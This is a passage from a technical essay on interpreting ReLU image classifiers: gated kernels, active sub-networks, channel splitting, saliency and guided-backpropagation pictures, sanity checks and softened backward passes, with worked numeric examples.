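|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of logistic regression | 83.8% |

The recognisable averages did worst. Noise averages are not composed kernels, and most of the noise was classified as an 8, so the other digits had fewer samples. The averages also reflect the gates opened by noise rather than by digits. Even so, the results are a reason to test the LeNet templates on real digits before drawing conclusions from how they look.

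### AlexNet and the apple

Molina repeated the analysis on a pretrained AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. The ungated kernels of its outputs showed dense, fine grid patterns and no recognisable objects. When he recomputed the kernels with the gates from a photograph of an apple, they showed patterns specific to each class, with object-like outlines. The first layer's 64 channels looked like striped edge filters of various orientations and widths. In the fifth convolution, only 72 of the 256 channels were active, and a few of them accounted for most of the activation. The class "Granny Smith" had by far the highest score.

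He attributes the contrast with LeNet to depth and to the variety of the images. Depth matters because an ungated kernel sums all paths, including many that are never open at the same time, and each additional layer multiplies the number of paths. Paths with opposite signs can cancel, so the resulting kernel may not resemble anything the network responds to.

MNIST digits vary much less than photographs. LeCun and Cortes scaled each digit to fit a 20×20 box and centred it by its centre of mass, so a loop or stroke tends to fall in the same place. An apple can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any size, against any background. Borji and Lin showed the effect of the data without a network by using average training images to classify test images. This correctly classified 63.1% of the test images on MNIST, but only 28.7% on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes.

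The architecture could be a third cause of the grid. AlexNet's first kernels are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, so most pixel columns fall under three kernel positions but every fourth column falls under only two. Its pooling blocks are 3 wide with stride 2, which also gives neighbouring positions unequal numbers of connections. The same mismatch produced the checkerboard in the dead pixel test. LeNet doesn't have it, because its convolutions have stride 1 and its pooling blocks don't overlap. The two networks also differ in depth and data, so comparing them can't separate the causes. Composing the kernels of an AlexNet with random weights would at least show how much of the grid is there before training.

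Molina also calls the gated AlexNet kernels numerically exact, meaning that multiplying them by the image gives the network's scores. This can't be true of the standard pretrained network, which has biases. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues found that the constant term, b(x), supplied an average of 78.5% of AlexNet's class scores over 100 ImageNet photographs. For five other classifiers, the share was between 81% and 95%. These percentages depend on which brightness counts as zero, because changing the zero point moves a constant between W(x)x and b(x). But if Molina left the biases out, his AlexNet kernels omit a term that can make up most of the score.

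Navarrete Michelini and colleagues also looked for templates in the gated kernels of several ImageNet classifiers but found none. When they traced the contributions of the biases back to the pixels and added them in, the maps still looked disordered, with positive and negative values side by side. Objects emerged only when they compared classes by assigning each pixel to the class it contributed to most. The pixels assigned to the top class clustered on the object.

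Their results and Molina's apple may be compatible, since an outline can appear in a gated kernel even if the network has learned nothing about apples. The gates follow the edges in the photograph, and the kernels of all thousand classes share them. If the kernels for "Granny Smith" and "fire engine" both show the apple's outline, the outline comes from the photograph. If only the first does, the weights for that class must contribute. One photograph also isn't enough to tell whether another apple in a different place would produce a similar kernel, or whether 72 active channels is typical for AlexNet.

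## Which channels are active for which inputs

For any one image, only the units whose gates are on contribute to a ReLU network's output. These units and their connections form the active sub-network for that image.

A channel could be specific to one class, for example active for nearly every image of an apple and inactive for nearly everything else. Or it could respond to a feature, such as an edge or a texture, that many classes use in different combinations. Comparing the active sub-networks of many images helps distinguish these possibilities.

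### Measuring the selection

The simplest measure of a channel's activity on an image is the share of its positions at which the gate is on. Averaging this share over the images of each class gives a table with one row per channel and one column per class. A channel that acted as a switch for one class would have a high value in that class's column and values near zero in the others. A unit whose gate is on may still contribute little, because its value or its outgoing weights may be small. A channel may also be important even though its gate is on for every image and so does not distinguish between images.

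Two images can be compared by dividing the number of units that are on for both by the number that are on for at least one. The fraction of units in the same state for both images is less useful when most units are off. Suppose a random 20% of the units are on for each image, chosen independently. The two images then agree on 68% of the units, mostly because those units are off for both. Of the units that are on for at least one image, only one in nine is on for both.

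In a convolution layer, the result also depends on whether one compares units or channels. If a digit moves a few pixels to the right, different units switch on, but they mostly belong to the same channels as before.

A stricter measure is the number of paths that are active for both images, since a path is active only if every gate along it is on. In fully connected layers, this is the product of the number of active units the images share in each layer. For example, if two digits each activate 60 of the digit classifier's 120 units and 42 of its 84 units, each digit has 60 × 42 = 2,520 active paths from each input to these layers to a given score. If the digits share two thirds of their active units in each layer, they share 40 × 28 = 1,120 of these paths, or 44%.

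In general, if two images share a fraction μ of their active units in each of n hidden layers, they share μⁿ of their active paths. *Deep Gated Networks* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) uses this exponential decline to explain why adding layers helps training up to a point. Different images share a smaller fraction of their active paths in a deeper network, which makes it easier to learn different outputs for them.

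### The output as a sum over paths

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, write the output of a network without biases as

f(x) = Σ φ(p) · v(p), over all paths p

Here φ(p) is the value of the pixel where the path starts if all the path's gates are on, and 0 otherwise, and v(p) is the product of the weights along the path. Only φ changes from image to image. The formula is the gated linear form with its matrix products written out. A bias would add paths that start at its own unit instead of at a pixel.

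The absolute-value network from earlier has four paths:

| Path | v | φ for (3, 1) | φ for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1, channel 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Pixel 2, channel 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pixel 1, channel 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pixel 2, channel 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Multiplying each φ by v and adding gives 3 − 1 = 2 for the first image and −1 + 3 = 2 for the second.

The dot product of two images' φ lists measures how similar the images are once the gates have acted. In a fully connected network it factorises:

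φ(x) · φ(x′) = (x · x′) · Λ(x, x′)

where Λ is the number of paths from any one pixel that are active for both images. The images (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a dot product of 6 but share no active path, so their similarity is 0. The images (3, 1) and (4, 1) have a dot product of 13 and share one active path per pixel, so theirs is 13.

The factorisation works in a fully connected network because every pixel has the same number of active paths. In a convolutional network the counts differ, so one has to multiply each pixel's contribution to the dot product by that pixel's path count.

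This similarity also affects training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that in very wide networks whose gates are fixed and independent of the initial weights, the similarity is proportional to the neural tangent kernel at the start of training. This kernel describes how much a small training step on one image changes the output for another, so two images that share no active path don't initially influence each other in these networks.

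### Training with borrowed gates

Lakshminarayanan and Singh built deep gated networks to separate the effect of the gates from that of the weights. Each has two networks of the same shape. The feature network supplies the gates, and the value network multiplies each of its units by the corresponding gate instead of applying ReLU.

They always trained the value network from random weights, but varied the source of the gates. In one version, the feature network had random weights and stayed frozen. In another, it was a frozen copy of a trained ReLU network. In a third version, both networks learned together, using smooth gates because a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope. The test accuracies, in per cent and averaged over five runs, were:

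| Task and network | Training method | Random gates | Gates learned separately | Gates from a trained network | Ordinary ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | SGD | 95.85 | 97.86 | 97.10 | 97.85 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adam | 96.02 | 98.22 | 97.82 | 98.14 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | SGD | 58.92 | 63.21 | 63.06 | 67.02 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Adam | 64.86 | 69.45 | 71.40 | 72.43 |
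| CIFAR-10, convolutional with global average pooling | SGD | 67.36 | 74.57 | 78.52 | 78.90 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with global average pooling | Adam | 67.09 | 77.12 | 79.68 | 80.32 |

Random gates lowered accuracy by about 2 points on MNIST and by 8 to 13 points on CIFAR-10. Gates learned in a separate network did as well as ReLU on MNIST but were 3 to 4 points less accurate on CIFAR-10.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh also tested gates from different stages of training. They trained the pooled CIFAR-10 network for 60 epochs, saved it every ten, and trained new weights with each saved set of gates. Accuracy rose steadily from 72% with the gates from epoch 10 to 79.43% with those from epoch 60.

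On a smaller task, telling 4s from 7s, they measured how well the path similarities between 200 images fitted the labels, and found that the fit improved during training. The images' dot products stay the same, so the improvement must have come from changes in the number of active paths the images share. They also cite a 2014 study by Srivastava and colleagues, who plotted the gate states of many images and found that active sub-networks were much more similar within a class than between classes.

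### Is the learned information in the gates?

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that "almost all useful information is stored in the gates", but their table supports this better for some networks than for others. Random gates already give fairly high accuracy, so the test is how much gates from a trained network improve on them. Trained gates close 95% to 97% of the gap between random gates and ordinary ReLU in the pooled convolutional network, but only 51% to 86% in the other four rows of the table.

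The larger problem is that a ReLU network's gates depend on its weights. To find the gates for a new test image, the feature network has to compute every hidden layer with its trained weights and record which values are positive. The experiment shows that these on-off states are enough for a new set of weights to reach similar accuracy if the new weights are trained on all the labels again. It doesn't show that the old weights contained little information, because the gates came from them.

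Training the gates alone also gives poor results. In *Deep Gated Networks*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh reached 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, less than the 59% to 67% they later got by training only the weights with random gates. The networks may differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that both the gates and the weights matter.

The accuracies call for some caution because each is the best test accuracy reached during a run, which biases every column upward. The networks are also small, and their best CIFAR-10 accuracy is 80%, compared with 89% for the ResNet whose effective receptive field Luo and colleagues measured.

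Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) take nearly the opposite view in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*. They argue that networks whose gates stay fixed throughout training often perform much like ReLU networks, which would make the weights more important than the gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh report that the experiments used a single hidden layer on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, and that ReLU was only marginally better. The two results are compatible, since random gates reduce accuracy only slightly on MNIST in both studies, and the large drops appear on CIFAR-10.

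### Units that work in several contexts

Fixed gates also make training easier to analyse, because the network is then linear for each input. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks* (2022) freezes the gates of ReLU networks for this reason, either at the start or after a period of ordinary training. Freezing them later keeps the simplified network closer to the original.

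Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, use gated deep linear networks, which consist of linear modules that gates switch on or off for each input. Giving every unit its own gate puts any ReLU network in this form, but the result is no easier to understand. Jarvis and colleagues therefore look for a version with as few modules as possible that still behaves like the ReLU network throughout training.

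In the main task, the input names an object and one of three contexts, and the output lists the object's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one. In the trained ReLU network, which had one hidden layer, some units were always on, and the rest formed three groups, each active in two of the three contexts. No unit was specific to a single context. Neuroscientists call this kind of response mixed selectivity. An engineer might instead build one module for the general properties and one for each context.

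Each of the three groups also affects the properties of all three contexts. When a group produces a wrong property, the others learn to cancel it. Looking at one group alone would therefore be misleading about what the network computes.

Jarvis and colleagues explain the sharing by learning speed. A gated network with one module per context learned more slowly than the ReLU network, while a version with shared groups closely matched the ReLU network's progress. They prove that no other gating would match it, although the last step of the proof relies on simulation to rule out the one-module-per-context design. With four or five contexts, there were as many groups as contexts, and each group was off in only one context, so the units became less specific as the number of contexts grew. When the network had a second hidden layer, the first-layer units were always on and the second-layer units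 switched on and off by context, again in groups active in two of three contexts.

A smaller test also suggests that learning speed matters. It used four data points that a flat boundary could separate, with different gaps between the two groups. The ReLU network followed whichever of two gating schemes learned faster. For gaps below about 1.6, this was the nonlinear scheme, even though a linear one would have been enough.

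These tasks are very different from image classification. Their inputs are lists with a 1 for the object, a 1 for the context and zeros elsewhere, whereas a photograph has no label for its context. Jarvis and colleagues also say that their approach is only useful when a few modules are enough. The theory gives a reason to expect shared units in classifiers, but finding out whether they occur requires examining trained networks.

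### Splitting a channel by its inputs

A channel that is active in several contexts may still respond to a single feature, such as a curve. If the channel is instead polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, different channels in the layer below should drive it for each feature.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, find polysemantic channels and split them. They first look for channels that matter to the scores of at least two classes. For each of these upper channels, they multiply the activation of each lower channel by the upper channel's gradient with respect to it, and add the products over all positions. They average these sums over the images of each class, which gives a list per class of how much each lower channel contributes. If the lists for two classes have a cosine similarity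 below 0.5, they count the upper channel as polysemantic.

One example is channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. The cosine similarity is 0.47, just below the cut-off.

The method splits a channel by replacing it with three. Suppose the channel's weights from three lower channels are (2, 3, 1), where the first lower channel matters for clocks, the second for cauliflowers and the third for neither in particular. The new clock channel gets the weights (2, 0, 1) and the new cauliflower channel gets (0, 3, 1). Both include the third lower channel, so the network subtracts a residual channel with weights (0, 0, 1) to avoid counting it twice. The total is still (2, 3, 1), so the network's output doesn't change.

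Across all the polysemantic channels they found in this layer, the new channels responded as follows, in per cent of the original channel's response:

| Images | Channel for class 1 | Channel for class 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 114 | −9 | 0 |
| Class 2 | −21 | 125 | 0 |

The two classes separate well on images not used for the split. But the method requires class labels, handles two meanings at a time, and has been tried only on a late layer, where channels are more likely to match classes. It also selects channels whose inputs differ between the classes, which are probably the easiest to split.

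*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele, Hesse and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. The method collects the inputs that excite a unit most and lists how much each lower unit contributes for each input. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into groups and chooses the number of groups. The method then gives each group its own subunit and divides the original weights among the subunits, so that these add up to the original unit's value before its activation function.

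On DINOv2, a vision transformer, DUNE raised a coherence score from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits. The score measures the similarity of the images that most strongly activate a unit. The best of the alternatives, which included sparse autoencoders, reached 56.9. DUNE kept accuracy at 84.3%, while most of the autoencoders lowered it by 1 to 7 points. When language models judged the images instead, DUNE came second to a matrix factorisation that lowered accuracy to 78.3%.

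The evidence that the subunits are meaningful comes from the coherence scores, which Bağcı and colleagues describe as imperfect substitutes for measuring whether a unit represents one concept. The unchanged accuracy is not evidence, because any division of the weights into parts that add up to the original, even a random one, would leave the output unchanged. The method splits each unit separately, so several subunits may represent the same thing.

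### A sub-network for each kind of image

Finding where two responses first diverge requires looking further back than the layer directly below. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, trace the differences back to the pixels by removing kernels from a trained network. They score each kernel by multiplying the values it produces by the gradient of the target channel, taking absolute values and averaging over positions. They then delete the lowest-scoring kernels without retraining and check how well the channel's response is preserved.

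Very few kernels are enough to predict some channels' responses. Channel 56 in the third convolution of AlexNet depends on 12,864 kernels, but the responses of a sub-network of 13 are highly correlated with the full channel's over 2,000 images. Its strongest connections detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre, which is a much simpler pattern than the channel's feature visualisation suggests.

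For polysemantic channels, Hamblin and colleagues computed the scores separately for each kind of image. One channel in the fifth convolution responds both to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The terrier sub-network still responded correctly to terriers after losing much of its response to cylinders, and vice versa for the cylinder sub-network. The two used much the same kernels in the first layer but increasingly different ones in later layers. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues randomly split a mixture of both kinds of image into two sets. The sub-networks for these sets were nearly the same, so the separation depends on the content of the images. This AlexNet was trained to keep as many weights as possible near zero, which may make its sub-networks easier to separate than those of an ordinary AlexNet.

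A channel can have separate sub-networks for different inputs and still have one meaning. Hamblin and colleagues also studied a channel that appears to detect concentric circles, and tested it on drawings of circular arcs. The sub-network for an arc at one angle still responded to arcs of other sizes, but no longer to arcs at other angles. Sub-networks for two different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels. Most people would still say this channel has one meaning, because the arcs are parts of the same shape. People consider the terriers and cylinders unrelated partly because no one can see what they have in common.

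### Explaining one decision with selected units

Even for a single image, the active sub-network can contain units that support different classes. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) therefore composes the kernel from only some of the active units. The method starts at the top layer, scores each unit by how much it raises the target class compared with the other classes, keeps the best few, and repeats the step one layer down. If it stops before reaching the first layer, it uses the full gated kernel for the remaining layers.

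Their own small example shows what this gains and loses. For inputs near (1, 4), the score for the positive class is

(x1 · (−1) + x2) − (x1 + x2 − 4) + 1 = 5 − 2 · x1

The first bracket comes from a hidden unit that supports the class, and the second from one that opposes it. The full gated kernel is (−2, 0), so a small change in x2 has no effect on the score. Keeping only the supporting unit gives the kernel (−1, 1), in which x2 appears to support the class. Lim and colleagues consider this kernel more consistent because it leaves out the opposing unit. It describes what the supporting unit contributes, but no longer describes how the score responds to the input.

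Tests of the method used a VGG-16 adapted to ten ImageNet classes. The insertion test adds pixels to an image in order of importance and measures how quickly the prediction improves, while the deletion test removes them and measures how quickly it gets worse. Selected units scored 0.936 for insertion, the best of seven methods, compared with 0.883 for the full gated kernel multiplied by the image. For deletion, where lower is better, they scored 0.179, compared with 0.215. Two methods that average gradients over a series of altered images did slightly better on deletion, with 0.168 and 0.176. The results depend on how many layers and units one selects.

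Starting from different units in the top layer can separate one decision into parts. For a photograph of a fox, one selection of units highlighted the eyes and another highlighted an ear. For a mantis that the network classified as a prison, the units supporting "prison" highlighted a background that looks like bars. These examples are individual pictures, and Lim and colleagues did not test their assumption that each top unit represents a feature such as an eye.

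### Switches or shared parts

Most channels in image classifiers seem to be shared by many classes rather than specific to one. In Molina's AlexNet, a photograph of an apple activated 72 of the 256 channels in the fifth convolution. If other classes activate a similar number, the average channel is active for about 280 of the 1,000 classes.

Channels become more selective towards the top of the network, where a channel may respond to only a few classes. The channel that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers still can't identify either class on its own. The next layer has to combine it with other channels, some of which respond to clocks but not cauliflowers. Such combinations also explain how images of the same class can have similar active sub-networks even though few channels are specific to that class.

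## Turning gradients into pictures of what a unit responds to

One backward pass through a ReLU network computes a unit's gradient, which is its gated composed kernel for the current image. A picture of this gradient is called a saliency map. In deep networks, saliency maps usually look like noise. Several methods alter the backward pass to get a clearer picture, but that picture no longer shows the kernel the network applied.

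### Saliency maps

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman start from a linear classifier, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel affects the class score. For a deep network, they approximate the class score near a given image by a linear function and interpret its weights the same way. With ReLU, this approximation is exact until a change in the image switches a unit on or off.

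Their map shows the absolute value of each kernel weight or, for colour images, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. The kernels (1, −1) and (1, 1) therefore have the same map, although the first responds to contrast and the second to brightness. For a small greyscale network, it is better to show the signs.

Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects in ImageNet photographs. Because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, they took the 5% of pixels with the highest map values as a sample of the object and the lowest 30% as a sample of the background, then used a colour-based method to find the outline. Their error rate in the 2013 localisation contest was 46.4%, without training on marked object positions. The winner did train on such positions and had an error rate of 29.9%.

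### Three rules for passing back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus used a different backward pass, called a deconvolutional network or deconvnet. It starts from one unit's activation and works down to the pixels. At each layer it puts pooled values back where the maxima were, sets negative values to zero, and applies the layer's kernels in reverse. Zeiler and Fergus removed the negative values because a feature map after ReLU has none, so its reconstruction shouldn't either. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the procedure matches backpropagation except at the ReLUs.

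In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network without max pooling and found that the deconvnet did not produce sharp pictures for the network's higher layers. They combined the two rules into a third, called guided backpropagation. In the table, z is the ReLU's input in the forward pass, and R is the signal that reaches the ReLU from above in the backward pass.

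| Method | Passes R down if | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | Units that are off |
| Deconvnet | R > 0 | Units with a negative signal |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | Both |

A network with two pixels, three hidden units and no biases shows the difference. For the image (3, 1), the three rules give:

| Unit | Kernel | Upper weight (R) | z | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided |
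|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 3 | 2 | (3, −3) | (3, −3) | (3, −3) |
| B | (1, 1) | −1 | 4 | (−1, −1) | – | – |
| C | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | – | (−1, 1) | – |
| Sum | | | | (2, −4) | (2, −2) | (3, −3) |

The network's output is 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2. Multiplying the image by the gradient also gives 2, but multiplying it by the deconvnet's picture gives 4, and by the guided picture 6. The guided picture shows the two pixels as equally important, but the second has twice the effect of the first. The error comes from leaving out unit B, which is on and lowers the output.

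In deeper networks, guided backpropagation also misses some of the ways a lower unit indirectly raises the output. If a lower unit inhibits an upper unit that inhibits the output, the lower unit raises the output. The gradient includes this effect, but the guided rule stops the negative signal at the upper unit. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out in a guided picture only if some path from it to the output has every ReLU on and every partial derivative positive. This is correct for positive values, but the second pixel in the example has no such path and still gets −3, unless one also removes negative values at the pixels.

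### Why a cleaner picture can be less faithful

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a network with one convolution layer, one fully connected layer and random weights, if the network has enough kernels. The choice of starting class score makes no difference.

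Suppose a patch is (2, 1) and there are eight kernels: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and their negatives. A gate is on if its kernel has a positive dot product with the patch. The first four do, and they add up to (3, 1), which points in nearly the same direction as the patch. With many random kernels, the match improves because the components in other directions cancel. The sum doesn't preserve the patch's contrast, since the patch (20, 10) turns on the same gates and also gives (3, 1).

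Random upper weights give each of these kernels a positive or negative factor. The guided rule drops the terms with negative factors, so every remaining term points towards the patch. The gradient keeps both signs, so its terms sum to noise. The deconvnet also gives noise in this network, because it doesn't use the gates and so has no information about the image. With max pooling added, the deconvnet starts to reproduce the image too, because the largest value in a block is usually positive and the recorded positions therefore mostly select units that are on.

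For 3×3 kernels on colour images, Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 kernels are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The number grows with kernel size, so the small kernels of convolutional networks help guided backpropagation produce clear pictures. The digit classifier has only six kernels in its first layer, too few for this guarantee.

The theorem doesn't cover trained weights, but Nie and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a trained VGG-16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the saliency map changed greatly when they started from a different class score, but the deconvnet and guided pictures stayed almost the same.

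### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such pictures depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the picture after each step. The gradient pictures changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation pictures did not change in any of the networks, even when all the weights were random. The guided backpropagation pictures also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no network.

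In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy passed 95%, so the networks had memorised the images without learning what the classes have in common. On an MNIST zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive values across most of the digit.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the image still produced recognisable pictures of a bird after several blocks of an Inception network had been given random weights. The values stayed similar in size, but their signs became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as randomisation began. The pictures stay most recognisable on MNIST, because pixels with the value zero stay at zero whatever the weights are, and the rest form the shape of the digit.

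*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights, in agreement with Adebayo and colleagues. But it also reports that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome also depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a picture may highlight that object whether or not the network has been trained. The study therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both produced different pictures for a random network. The paper concludes that these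 results give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the upper layers' weights in a trained network are not independent of the kernels below them. Guided backpropagation can apparently show which part of an image a network uses, even if it is poor at showing which class that part supports. However, its values are not the network's weights on the pixels.

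The test is still used. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation. But passing is weak evidence, because a random pattern generated from the weights would also change whenever they did.

### Softening the gates on the way back

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, propose a different change, which they revised in 2026. They run the network forwards as usual, but in the backward pass they multiply the signal at each ReLU by a soft gate:

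Φ(z/τ), with τ = 0.6

Here Φ is the normal distribution function that also appears in GELU. The gate is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.31 at z = −0.3 and 0.05 at z = −1, so a unit that is only just off still contributes. Max pooling gets a similar treatment. Instead of sending the whole signal to the largest value in a block, they give each value i the share

exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ), with τ = 0.3

where the sum runs over the block. They call the result a soft pullback. It differs from guided backpropagation in that it keeps negative signals. The argument by Nie and colleagues therefore doesn't carry over, since random upper weights would still cancel.

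The soft gate is justified because a small change in the image can flip a unit near its threshold. Suppose the unit's input is z for the current image and, across similar images, is normally distributed around z with standard deviation τ. The share of those images that open the gate is then Φ(z/τ), so the soft gate is the gate's average value over those images. If the gates also vary independently, the product of their averages equals the average of their products, and the softened kernel is the average of the gated kernels for those images.

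In the three-unit network, the image (2.3, 2) is close to the point where A and C switch. Their inputs are 0.3 and −0.3, so their soft gates are 0.69 and 0.31. B stays fully on.

| Kernel | Value |
|---|---|
| True kernel at this image (A and B on) | (2, −4) |
| True kernel beyond the boundary (B and C on) | (−2, 0) |
| Softened kernel | (0.77, −2.77) |

The softened kernel is 0.69 times the first plus 0.31 times the second, as the justification requires. This works without the independence assumption when there is a single hidden layer, but it can fail with more layers. For example, if two gates on the same path are always in the same state and are on for half the images, the path is open for half the images, but the product of the average gates is a quarter. Units in a convolutional network often share pixels, so some dependence of this kind is likely.

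Satkiewicz and colleagues can also take several steps along the softened kernel. Each step normalises the kernel to length 1, adds 20 times the result to the image and recomputes the kernel. The picture is the difference between the image after five steps and the original. Every step would raise the score if the gates stayed fixed, but in practice they change, which lets a faint feature grow stronger from step to step.

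After ten steps towards the class "ostrich", photographs that contained no ostrich acquired necks, beaks and fur-like textures. The same procedure with ordinary gradients mostly produced noise. These examples show that the direction contains recognisable class features, including ones absent from the photograph.

### Results on ImageNet

They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet50, VGG11 and PVT, a vision transformer. In each network they compared four gradient methods with their softened counterparts on five measures. The measure they emphasise is infidelity, the average of

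(predicted change in score − actual change in score)²

The prediction multiplies each pixel's value in the picture by the change in that pixel. The changes come from replacing square patches with random values. Rescaling each picture for the best fit before scoring means that only the relative sizes and signs of its values matter.

The three-unit network shows what infidelity rewards. The table gives the effect of changing one pixel of (2.3, 2) by 1:

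| Change | Actual effect | Gradient predicts | Softened kernel predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel +1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| First pixel −1 | 0.8 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Second pixel +1 | −1.2 | −4.0 | −2.8 |
| Second pixel −1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The gradient is exactly right when no gate flips but badly wrong when one does. The softened kernel is never exactly right, but its mean squared error is 1.99, compared with 3.92 for the gradient. After rescaling, the errors are 1.97 for the softened kernel and 2.16 for the gradient, and no fixed kernel can do better than 1.96. Infidelity measured with large changes is therefore lower for a kernel that averages over several gate patterns, even though the gradient is correct for small changes.

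The average infidelities on ImageNet were:

| Network | Gradient | Softened kernel | Gradient, five steps | Softened kernel, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.3 | 6.0 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VGG11 | 100.1 | 16.3 | 18.5 | 5.6 |
| PVT | 8.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 1.6 |

With five steps, the new method reduces infidelity by factors of 5.5, 3.3 and 2.8. On ResNet50, one backward pass gives almost all of the benefit. PVT uses GELU instead of ReLU. Satkiewicz and colleagues held its gates fixed in the backward pass, much as Golden did with language models, and did not soften them further, so the PVT results provide little evidence about soft gates.

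Overall, the new method was better in 46 of 60 comparisons, worse in seven and inconclusive in seven. It was better in all 12 comparisons on infidelity, all 12 on focus, which measures how much of the picture falls on the right object in a mosaic of photographs, and 11 of 12 on stability under slight noise. It was better in only 11 of 24 comparisons on the other two measures, which are correlations between a picture's values and the effect of altering the pixels.

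A separate check compares the picture for the correct class with the picture for a random one. On ResNet50, the average correlation between the two was 0.002 for five gradient steps and 0.212 for five softened steps (lower is better). The other two networks showed the same tendency. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the pictures correlate because classes share visual features. This is plausible, but the correlation also resembles the problem with guided backpropagation. A weight-randomisation test would help settle the matter, but they don't report one.

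### What a softened kernel describes

Multiplying a softened kernel by the image doesn't reproduce the unit's output, even in a network without biases. For (2.3, 2), the product is −3.8, while the output is −3.4. The softened kernel summarizes what the network might do to similar images, and τ determines how similar they have to be. As τ approaches zero, the soft gates become hard and the softened kernel becomes the gated composed kernel. As τ grows, every gate approaches ½ and max pooling approaches average pooling, so in a network without skip connections the softened kernel approaches a scaled-down version of the ungated composed kernel.

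The choice of τ affects infidelity. On ResNet50, infidelity was 6.0 at the standard setting of τ = 0.6, compared with 25.5 at 0.3, 7.8 at 0.4 and 6.6 at 1.

SmoothGrad averages true gated kernels directly by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the gradients, so it doesn't need to assume that gates are independent. On ResNet50, its infidelity was 66.9, eleven times that of the softened kernel, although the two should score about the same if softening only approximates this average. SmoothGrad's noisy copies may be too close to the original image, or too unlike real photographs, to flip the same gates. Softening may also do something other than average over nearby images. Comparing it with averages over different kinds and amounts of noise would help to tell these explanations apart. Softening is also faster, taking 0.1 seconds for ten images on a laptop compared with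 2.6 for SmoothGrad.

### Finding the input that excites a unit most

All the methods so far explain a unit's response to a given image. Activation maximisation needs no such image. Simonyan and colleagues look for an image x that makes the class score S as large as possible, minus a penalty for strong pixel values:

S(x) − λ · Σ x(i)²

One method starts from a blank image and repeatedly changes the pixels along the gradient of a class's raw score. It uses the raw score rather than the class probability because lowering the scores of other classes can also raise the probability. The circuits researchers' feature visualisation is a similar method.

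In a ReLU network, the image x that maximizes the objective is a scaled copy of its own gated composed kernel, unless the maximum lies on a kink. The slope of the objective is zero at the maximum, so 2λx equals the unit's gradient at x, which is the gated composed kernel. A first-layer unit has the same kernel for every image, so the method returns that kernel, up to scale.

Units in higher layers can have several maxima. In the absolute-value network from earlier, both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), suitably scaled, are maxima, and each run finds at most one. A run that starts from a blank image finds neither, because both ReLU inputs are zero and the software returns a zero gradient. Zeiler and Fergus note more generally that the method requires a careful choice of starting image and doesn't show how much an input can vary and still excite the unit.

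To show this variation, one can run a whole dataset through the network and collect the image patches that excite a unit most. In the absolute-value network, these would include both kinds of contrast. Zeiler and Fergus show the top nine patches for each channel next to their deconvnet pictures, because patches alone can be misleading. In one case the patches seemed to have little in common, but the pictures showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background.

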